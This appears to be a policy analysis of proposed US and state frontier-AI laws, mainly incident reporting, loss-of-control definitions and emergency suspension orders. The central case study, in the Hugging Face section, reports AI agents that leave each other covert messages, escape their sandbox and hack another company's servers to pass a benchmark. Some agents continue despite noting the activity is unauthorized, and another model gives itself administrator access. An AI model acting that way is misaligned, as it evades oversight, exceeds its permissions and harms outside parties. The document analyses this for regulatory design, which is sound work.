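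xAI has raised a related question in court. In December 2025 it sued over a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The frontier laws should be safer on trade secrets because they allow redactions. The clause that might let a company hide a weak score therefore also helps defend the law.

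### Would the reports help the wrong people, or nobody?

Detailed reports could help criminals find weak safeguards and help competitors copy successful methods. Redacting methods, but not results, would address most of the first concern. Section 4(d) limits the second because it does not require companies to disclose training data or computing methods, which they guard most closely. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the documents that define how their models should behave, and CSET takes this as evidence that businesses can manage such disclosure.

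CSET accepts that the government may want to keep rivals uncertain about a new capability for a while, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

There is more evidence for the objection that transparency reports are paperwork that informs nobody. Few people will read a long system card, and the index suggests that even experts often cannot check the tests. Disclosure has also had disappointing results in other fields. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. A 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues found that the apparent benefit was largely due to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the figures.

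Transparency reports can be useful even if few ordinary customers read them. A rival's engineers, an insurer or a state attorney general can read one closely, and others can simplify it for the public. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for instance, turns reports into trading cards that let people compare models' safety evidence and spot gaps in the companies' reporting. A legal duty to report also makes a false report risky for the company, even if only one person notices the mistake.

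None of this helps if the report contains too little to check. Section 4(d) requires only "information relating to" each topic, which a developer might try to satisfy with a single sentence. The bill would let Commerce set the reports' format, and a standard page listing each test's threshold, score and method would probably help readers more than a longer list of required topics.

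## How would incident reporting work?

A transparency report describes a model at its release, while incident reports cover failures that come to light later or involve models outsiders have never used. Developers now largely decide which of these failures to reveal. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, complained that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

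Requiring companies to report serious incidents also means deciding who receives the reports, whether near misses count and what happens after a report arrives. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and found that the systems differed on these points, among others.

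### What counts as an incident

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

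In California, New York and Illinois, developers have to report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. A spy could copy a leading model's weights and keep them for later, and the developer would not have to tell any of the three states. By the time the law required a report, it would be too late to prevent the first injuries.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, defined incidents too broadly. It would have counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which, read literally, includes every successful jailbreak, even one that only makes a chatbot swear. The July bill dropped that item and added the items on harm and deception.

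| Text | Normal deadline | Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Loss of control, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days | Not an incident | Not an incident |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | Not an incident | Not an incident |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 72 hours | Not an incident | Not an incident |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Incident | Incident only if it leads to a listed harm, such as a serious cyberattack |
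| Great American AI Act, June draft | 15 days | Incident | Incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours | Incident | Incident |

The European code is the only one of these texts that would clearly cover the case of the woman who had a stroke because of a chatbot's advice. A developer that follows the code must report serious harm to one person's health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

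The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". The term could cover any test model that gets out of its sandbox, the closed environment where the company runs it, or only a model that the company can't shut down. Two companies could therefore have the same accident and only one might report it. Section 3 lists the regulations that the Commerce Department must or may write, and a definition of this term is not among them, so Congress should probably define it in the bill.

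The bill and its penalties cover every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This closes a gap in the state laws, whose fines apply only to large developers. The June draft would have exempted any company with $50 million or less in yearly revenue, even one that had raised billions from investors.

### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline is of little use unless the law specifies what a company must know before the time starts to run. Suppose that on day 1 a security engineer notices an unusually large transfer from the server that holds a model's weights. On day 3 the company learns from the logs that someone used a stolen password and that the transfer was the same size as the weights. On day 17 outside investigators confirm the theft.

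Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That would probably be day 3, so the report would be due on day 6. The June draft allowed 15 days from when the developer "discovers" an incident. Under that draft, a company could have reported as late as day 32 by arguing that it discovered the theft only when the investigators confirmed it. California's SB 53 also counts from discovery for the incidents it covers.

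The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 already had a "reasonable belief" test in nearly the same words. The test makes it harder for a company to delay by waiting for certainty, but it still depends on what the company has learned. If a developer doesn't check its logs and so never learns the facts, the 72 hours don't begin.

### What a first report can contain

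Three days is long enough for a developer to establish that an incident happened, but often too short to find out why. At that stage, the FRONTIER Act requires the report to give only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though Commerce can require more by regulation. The developer can amend the report later, but section 4 does not clearly require it to file a fuller account once it understands the cause.

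The European code has better rules for follow-up reports. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include a root cause analysis. Commerce could copy this schedule in its regulations, since it has the power to set reporting procedures.

Explaining the cause well also depends on evidence that a company might delete. Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public information is not enough to explain why an agent caused harm. Investigators may need the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep these records and give them to investigators on request. Section 4 requires developers to keep redacted passages and audit reports for years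 but has no similar rule for incident logs.

### Emergencies

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the FRONTIER Act gives the developer 24 hours from discovery to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. Reporting to law enforcement makes sense for a cyberattack in progress, but works less well if a model has helped someone make a pathogen, because public health officials would also need to know. California's law lets the developer report to whichever authority suits the danger, including a public safety agency.

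The emergency clause is also ambiguous. The duty to report to Commerce within 72 hours applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on emergencies, which mentions only law enforcement. A developer could conclude that it should report the most dangerous incidents to law enforcement instead of Commerce. The sponsors presumably meant developers to report to both, and Congress could make that clear by adding a few words.

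The ordinary reporting deadline starts when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but the emergency deadline starts only when the developer "discovers" the incident. It would make more sense to require less certainty when lives are at risk, since a false alarm would take up a few hours of police time.

### Who receives the reports and who investigates

Developers would send incident reports under the FRONTIER Act to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The June draft would have sent them to the director of CAISI, which the draft would also have established by statute (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In either case, developers would know which federal office to contact, which they do not now.

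The Under Secretary must read every developer's report but may choose whether to read reports from the public. Victims of an attack may know about it before the developer does, yet if a hospital reported that an AI agent was inside its network, the Under Secretary would have no duty to open the message. An agency should at least sort complaints by urgency, even if it doesn't investigate them all.

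Section 4 does not specify what happens next. It gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents or question employees about an incident. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the reporting rules and could then get evidence through the court, but this would be a slow way to find out what went wrong.

Section 4 also does not require Commerce to warn anyone else. If thieves got in through a flaw in software that every developer uses, the other companies would need to know within hours. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other, which may help, but not every developer is a member.

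Congress and the president would get an anonymized summary of the incidents every year, starting by January 1, 2028. The bill does not require Commerce to publish it, whereas California must publish its summary. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve, because if a summary mentioned a large theft of weights, readers would have only a handful of companies to guess from. Officials might respond by removing so much detail that nobody could learn from the summary.

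### How aviation separates learning from punishment

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles Airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

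The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, puts many of the accounts in a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards. The program has received more than two million reports.

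Pilots have a strong reason to take part because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the FAA can still investigate using evidence it finds elsewhere.

Under a separate system, airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, of any accident and of certain dangerous failures, such as a fire in flight. The board can issue subpoenas and recommend changes, but it cannot fine anyone. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to contribute expertise, but bars their lawyers and insurers from the investigation. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute the wording.

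This system can still fail if no one acts on the reports. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA had failed to act on data showing more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and planes there over the previous three years, according to Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA's safety management system*. That is about 14 a day. The FAA had enough reports but needed someone with a duty to look for patterns in them and respond.

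The NTSB also depends on others to carry out its advice. In March 2026 it backed a revised House bill on aviation safety, but most of the victims' families wanted stricter requirements to ensure the reforms happened (Funk, 2026, *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill*).

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary who receives the incident reports would also write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the outside assessors. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports too, and those who did could sue developers for violating section 4. The recipients might therefore use a developer's report of its own failure against it.

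Congress could reduce the conflict by having a separate body receive near-miss reports, as NASA does, while the Under Secretary continued to receive reports of actual incidents. It could also create an independent board to investigate the worst cases. The closest American precedent for digital incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, began work in 2022. In 2024 it published a detailed account of how hackers stole government emails through Microsoft's cloud and blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. But the board had no subpoena power and was established under an executive order. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. An AI board would need a statute to be much more durable.

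Aviation is an imperfect model for AI incident reporting. A pilot who reports a mistake is one of many thousands, while a frontier developer is a large company with lawyers and perhaps seven competitors. Waiving a penalty could save a developer far more money than it would save a pilot, so the conditions for a waiver should be stricter. Engineers can also usually work out why a plane crashed, but it may be impossible to explain fully why a model behaved as it did.

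### The November revisions

Trahan's updated version of the bill responds to some of these problems. It covers near misses, deception of developers, harm to critical infrastructure and incidents that a developer should have known about. Trahan has so far released only a summary, and the final wording could differ from it.

Requiring developers to report incidents they should have known about would remove the incentive not to look for them. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, officials could have asked whether a reasonably careful company would have noticed sooner than OpenAI did. But almost any warning sign looks obvious afterwards, and a developer could miss its deadline before anyone there knew of the incident. Congress could avoid the deadline problem by penalizing careless monitoring separately and applying the 72-hour deadline only to incidents the developer actually knew about.

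The European code has developers look for incidents in news stories, police reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems to them. This approach is more practical because a company can follow the list without having to guess what a judge will later think it should have noticed.

Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters, but they are hard to define for AI. The FAA counts a near midair collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, or when a pilot reports a danger of collision. AI has no comparable measure of how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. If every blocked request for instructions to make a weapon counted, companies would have to file far too many reports. One workable rule might cover cases where a model got past at least one major safeguard and only luck,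 an outsider or the last remaining safeguard prevented serious harm.

Adding critical infrastructure would matter most for harms below the catastrophic threshold. Suppose a criminal tells a model to shut down a town's water plant for two days, and ten people fall seriously ill. Two days without clean water seems a good enough reason to tell the government, but under the July text, the developer could argue that this is not an incident, because the harm is far below 50 serious injuries and nobody lost control of the model.

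The July text already covered deception of developers, but only where it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could decide that a model that switched off its own monitoring during a routine coding task had not demonstrated such a risk. The revised wording will add the most if it takes that decision away from the developer, or at least requires the developer to record how it decided.

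After the attack on Hugging Face, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's cosponsors, called for the bill to go beyond reporting and include language on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### Too many reports, too little candor, or a leak?

Opponents of reporting rules have good examples of agencies overwhelmed by reports. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank can face a large fine for missing a suspicious payment but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent one, so it reports both. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar incentive, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to report.

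Commerce is less likely to be flooded with reports here because few companies would file them. If eight developers each filed one report a week, it would receive about 400 a year, which a small team could read carefully. The June draft's rule on failed safeguards could have produced thousands, and a careless definition of near misses still might. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET have proposed a hybrid system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. That seems a sensible way to handle lesser events. Companies would have to report serious incidents quickly, but could send in near misses in batches, with fewer details.

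Developers may be less candid about an incident if it reveals that they broke their own safety framework, which is itself a violation of section 4. A cautious lawyer might tell engineers to investigate less, write less down or describe a loss of control as a software bug. Mandatory reporting cannot easily fix this, because the government depends on the company to notice and describe most incidents.

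The June draft would have given companies unusually strong protection by exempting information they gave CAISI from public records requests and barring every level of government from using that information to regulate the activity it described. The draft didn't make clear whether these protections covered incident reports, since the clause referred to CAISI's general duties and the reporting rule was in another section. If they did, they went too far, because officials who learned from a report that a safeguard didn't work might have been unable to use the report to require a better one. Section 4 of the July bill has no such limit on how officials use reports.

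Something between the two would probably work better. Congress could waive or reduce penalties for a developer that promptly reports an honest mistake and fixes it, while keeping full penalties for companies that hide incidents or act recklessly. It could also keep the report itself out of court but let victims use the underlying facts. CIRCIA already gives cyber incident reports some protections like these. The European code offers weaker protection by recognizing that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

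Leaks are also a danger. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they took any data, but it had to warn the plants that someone might have seen their plans. A collection of reports on recent failures at every leading AI developer would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials with a specific need to know, which helps, but it doesn't limit how much the files contain. A first report rarely needs to include the exact prompt that defeated a safeguard or how thieves reached the weights. Officials could read that material on the company's premises, or store it on a classified system, and keep only a short description in the main file. That description would be enough to alert other developers to check the same software.

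## Would such rules have caught the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other systems?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the deadline might have fallen two days after the company announced its role. California's SB 53 probably required no report. Whether any rule would have alerted officials before the break-in depends on what a few undefined words mean and whose knowledge counts as the company's.

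### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. It meant to keep many of the agents running on them offline and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server and then used the server to reach the internet. In July the company tested one of these models, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Agents stuck on the 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved went looking for answers on other companies' systems.

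Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They were trying to pass the test, and in many cases they already had an answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical, while others noted that it was probably unauthorized and carried on.

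Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On July 19 an alert on its own systems prompted OpenAI to investigate, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. So OpenAI learned of the attack partly from its own investigation and partly from Hugging Face.

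OpenAI announced its role on July 21. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

The main dispute is whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. California's lawsuit alleges it ignored or missed warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some signals should have triggered an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for its response in early July did not know about the agents' message board. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

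### The other incidents

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures in the weeks before August 24 (LawAI (2026)). Mitchell also reports that an OpenAI agent hacked "Germany's Wiki", but doesn't give a date or identify the site, so there is too little detail to test a reporting rule against that incident.

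The incidents Anthropic disclosed later, the visa applications and the false police tip, are better documented but hard to fit into any of these rules. Neither incident injured anyone or involved breaking into a system, so only a broad definition of "loss of control" or of a near miss would clearly cover them. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would also have started months after the first visa application.

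The British case exposes a different gap, because the American laws and bills put the reporting duty on developers and the institute is a tester. If a model escaped from the institute's computers, the company that built the model might have to report the escape once it found out, but the institute would not.

### How each rule applies to Hugging Face

The deadlines in this table count from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

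| Rule | Does it list such an attack? | Does it cover tests before release? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal practice in July 2026 | No | Only if the developer submits the model | None | Nobody |
| California (SB 53) | Probably not | Yes | August 4, if it applied | Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Disputed | July 25 | The Commission's AI Office |
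| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably | Yes | July 23 | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Very probably | Presumably | July 23 or earlier | Presumably the same |

In July the federal government had set no deadline for such a report and designated no office to receive it. Executive Order 14409 is designed around a planned release, so it gave OpenAI no reason to submit a research prototype. OpenAI's account of its initial response describes work with Hugging Face, JFrog (which makes the server software) and the security firm CrowdStrike, but mentions no government agency.

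California's SB 53 was already in force, but it counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury, and the damage was far below its catastrophic threshold. Mitchell also reports that state laws do not cover what happened. SB 53 does have an item on models that deceive their developers, worded almost exactly like the one in the federal bill. Even if that item applied, the 15 days allowed by the reporting clause (reproduced by Counsel Stack) would have ended two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement.

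The European code fits better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it. But the AI Act's disputed research exemption could well cover the prototype, which did most of the damage. The exemption is a weaker defense for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched on July 9. Agents running on that model copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that the version it was testing had reduced safeguards and that no customer could use it. In any case, the Commission could not fine a developer until August 2.

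### What counts as losing control?

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the attack would most naturally count as a "loss of control" of a frontier model. OpenAI might first argue that the prototype was not a frontier model, since the definition covers only models "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce. That argument looks weak because the bill requires each incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use, which shows that its drafters had unreleased models in mind.

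The undefined phrase "loss of control" is harder to apply, and the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) repeats it without explanation. If it means a model acting outside its developer's limits, the attack easily qualifies, as do the agents' unauthorized visits to the internet in May. If it means the developer cannot stop the model, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the attack does not qualify. It stopped the hacking tests soon after the July 19 alert and reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models by July 23, although it found and shut down one more version on July 29.

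OpenAI seems to favor the narrow meaning. It called the attack a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which suggests that it doesn't count the attack as one. But OpenAI went nine days without knowing that its agents had entered another company's systems, and it is hard to see how a developer can control a model without knowing what the model is doing.

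The bill's deception item covers the attack less reliably. The agents fooled OpenAI's computers with forged credentials, but a lawyer could argue that they never tried to mislead the company itself. The item also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI might claim this exclusion because ExploitGym encourages models to attack, though the exercises called for attacks on practice targets, not on the barriers around the test or on another company. The exclusion could not apply to some of the earlier misbehavior, which happened in ordinary training. In one case, an agent was only trying to complete a spreadsheet.

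Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI described the attack as a warning to the whole world, so it would find it hard to argue that this condition wasn't met.

### When the clock would have started

OpenAI's technical report suggests four dates on which the company might have had the "reasonable belief" that starts the bill's 72 hours.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
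|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27 | Responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5 | Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the internal server | July 8 | July 20 |
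| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack | July 23 | August 4 |

If the reporting period started on July 20, the bill would have added little, because Commerce could have read OpenAI's announcement before the report was due. A report due on July 8 would have reached Commerce three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had taken the compromised server offline and told JFrog about the flaw in its software, but had also restarted the hacking tests.

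Section 4 would not have let Commerce stop those tests. The duty to report might still have helped inside OpenAI, because someone would have had to ask what the agents had been doing in order to decide whether to file. The leaders handling the July 5 compromise might then have heard from the team that saw the message board in May.

The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. American courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs, which favors an early date. OpenAI could answer that a team that noticed odd behavior in a training run had no reason to believe it was a critical safety incident. The bill also does not define "loss of control", which makes that answer more plausible.

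Judging by the summary, Trahan's November revisions would make an early report more likely. The July 5 server compromise looks like a near miss even if OpenAI had not lost control in the narrow sense. So does an episode on May 26, when agents in unrelated research used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. If the law covered incidents that a developer should have known about, officials could also cite OpenAI's admission about early signals.

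Even a good near-miss rule would probably not have caught the beginning, because the first message on the board, on May 12, was just a request for a missing file.

### Could Congress require containment?

Rep. Suhas Subramanyam told an audience at CSIS on August 24 that the FRONTIER Act assumes developers will contain their models, with outside assessors checking on them. Kelley reports that Subramanyam wants the bill to include explicit guidelines and is asking for advice on how to write them. Two weeks earlier, he and other lawmakers had written to OpenAI asking for more information about the escape.

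A rule that only required a sandbox would not have helped, because OpenAI already had one and had tested it. The agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Rules on monitoring might do more. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had studied the attack by then, so the July version might have done worse.

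An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it, as happened on June 27. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Congress could turn that into a general duty to monitor dangerous internal tests and pause any test whose model leaves its sandbox, while letting developers choose the technology. That duty would be less likely to go out of date than detailed instructions for building a sandbox.

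A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Officials could use that power only if they knew about the danger, and in this case OpenAI was already stopping its tests by the time it understood what had happened.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

OpenAI and Hugging Face published far more than any of these rules would have made public. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it and released a detailed, often embarrassing technical report in August. It also let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine the models' behavior and publish their own findings. Delangue praised its cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A report under the FRONTIER Act would have been confidential, and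 the threat of penalties might have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious about publishing anything else.

But OpenAI had little choice about disclosing this attack. Hugging Face had announced it, reported it to law enforcement and found an OpenAI server's name in its own records, so it would probably have identified OpenAI soon.

Incidents that no outsider knows about are a better test of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw on July 6, but the public did not get a full account of the earlier warning signs until late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights a separate incident from that account. On July 19, another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, used material left behind by the earlier agents to give itself administrator access. This happened inside OpenAI's own systems, so no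 outside victim could have reported it.

Hugging Face's public policy manager, Ian Reynolds, called for "better standardized disclosure and transparency requirements" at the August event. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI went further, saying voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting, more visibility into companies' internal use of models, and the ability to investigate serious incidents.

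The power to investigate would matter most for the main dispute in this case. Nearly all the public evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI, and the outside review by METR and Redwood examined the models' behavior. California and the FTC demanded records under general consumer law only after the attack became public. A federal investigator with subpoena power could ask the team that noticed the agents in May whom it told and what they did about it.

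## What would the bills before Congress change, and would they override state law?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would impose binding federal duties on frontier developers and give the Commerce Department a legal way to stop a dangerous model. The July 2026 text would also bar states from regulating several of the same subjects. A revision that Rep. Lori Trahan outlined in November would instead make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. Congress has passed neither version, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

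### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws, according to LawAI. Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to act. In June 2026 the two released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It covered much more than frontier models, including workforce training, fraud and the energy use of data centers, according to DLA Piper.

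The July bill dropped nearly all of that. Its nine sections deal only with frontier AI, so fewer committees have jurisdiction over it and members have fewer reasons to object. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. One sponsor said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

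The two versions also rely on different offices. The June draft would have established CAISI by statute and had it write voluntary standards, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill would instead give the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to write binding rules. It doesn't mention CAISI, which would still have no basis in statute.

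The new Under Secretary might not be very independent, because the Commerce secretary would fill the post without Senate confirmation and the bill sets no fixed term. The bill also doesn't authorize any money for the office. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of the ownership registry. Congress could fund the office separately, and the bill's value would depend heavily on whether it did.

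### Which developers would be covered

The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier adds to the duties of the one below. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, summaries of internal-use risks, registration |
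| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Adequacy assessments by an IVO |

A developer would have to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a higher tier. Suppose a laboratory has spent $3 billion on AI development over 36 months and earned $40 million from a few research contracts. Its spending is three times the minimum for a large developer, but its revenue is $10 million below the minimum. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit, and it would not have to register. If it kept its model in-house, it would not have to publish a transparency report either.

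Safe Superintelligence could be such a company. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the laboratory's value at $32 billion and the length of its website at about 320 words. The company has said that it will not sell a product until it has built a safe superintelligence. The post welcomes the registry as a way to see who is working at frontier scale, but a laboratory with almost no revenue would not have to register.

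The revenue test makes sense for sparing small businesses, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI isn't small. Congress could cover such companies by using the spending test alone.

Another weakness in the definition of an affiliate is that the U.S. House of Representatives text requires control to run "through an intermediary", whereas California's definition also covers direct control. Read literally, the House wording would let a rich parent company put its AI laboratory in a directly owned subsidiary and leave the parent's revenue out of the count. A judge would probably resist that reading, but adding the word "directly" would be safer.

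The Under Secretary would have to review the compute and money thresholds every two years but could only raise them, not lower them. That conflicts with the bill's instruction to set them at levels that capture the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may need less compute, and only Congress could lower the threshold. The sponsors may have wanted to assure smaller companies that officials would not gradually extend the law to them. They could give that assurance and still let the Under Secretary extend the law to an individual model after finding, in a published decision, that it was dangerous.

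### Penalties and emergency orders

The bill would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a company that reported an incident 60 days late could owe $60 million. California's fines do not accrue daily.

Section 8 goes further and lets the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work like this:

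1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which can last 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the department. The secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
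3. The secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

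If the developer and the secretary both took all the time allowed, the hearing decision would come on day 40, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Before then, a judge could review the provisional order only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The summer's restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 would each have fitted within the term of a single provisional order, so no judge would have examined the evidence.

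The developer would still be better off than Anthropic was in June. It would get a statement of the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The public might learn much less, because the secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

The emergency power could also be used when the disaster itself may be years away. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A secretary could therefore argue that any model with a material chance of helping someone build a biological weapon already poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could narrow the power by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

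A suspension order would automatically extend to modified copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would work best on a model that only its developer controls. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, Commerce could stop the developer from distributing them but could do little about the existing copies.

### Would this end the informal system?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way, a right that Executive Order 14409 expressly denies. These provisions respond to criticism of the administration's unwritten licensing system.

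However, officials could get around it by giving a different reason. A future secretary could use export controls again, as Commerce did against Anthropic, and justify the restriction as protecting American technology rather than preventing a catastrophe. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial" part of the real reason.

Section 8 would do even less about quiet requests like the one to OpenAI, which had no legal force. A company might still agree to such a request if it fears losing federal contracts or an export license.

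The July text also gives Commerce few options for a danger that is serious but not urgent. An outside assessor could recommend a fix, but the developer could probably refuse it. Trahan's November summary includes corrective orders, which would presumably let the government require a fix without suspending the model. If the final text supports that reading, these orders would fill one of the bill's largest gaps. Officials might also act sooner, because a correction is easier to order than a shutdown.

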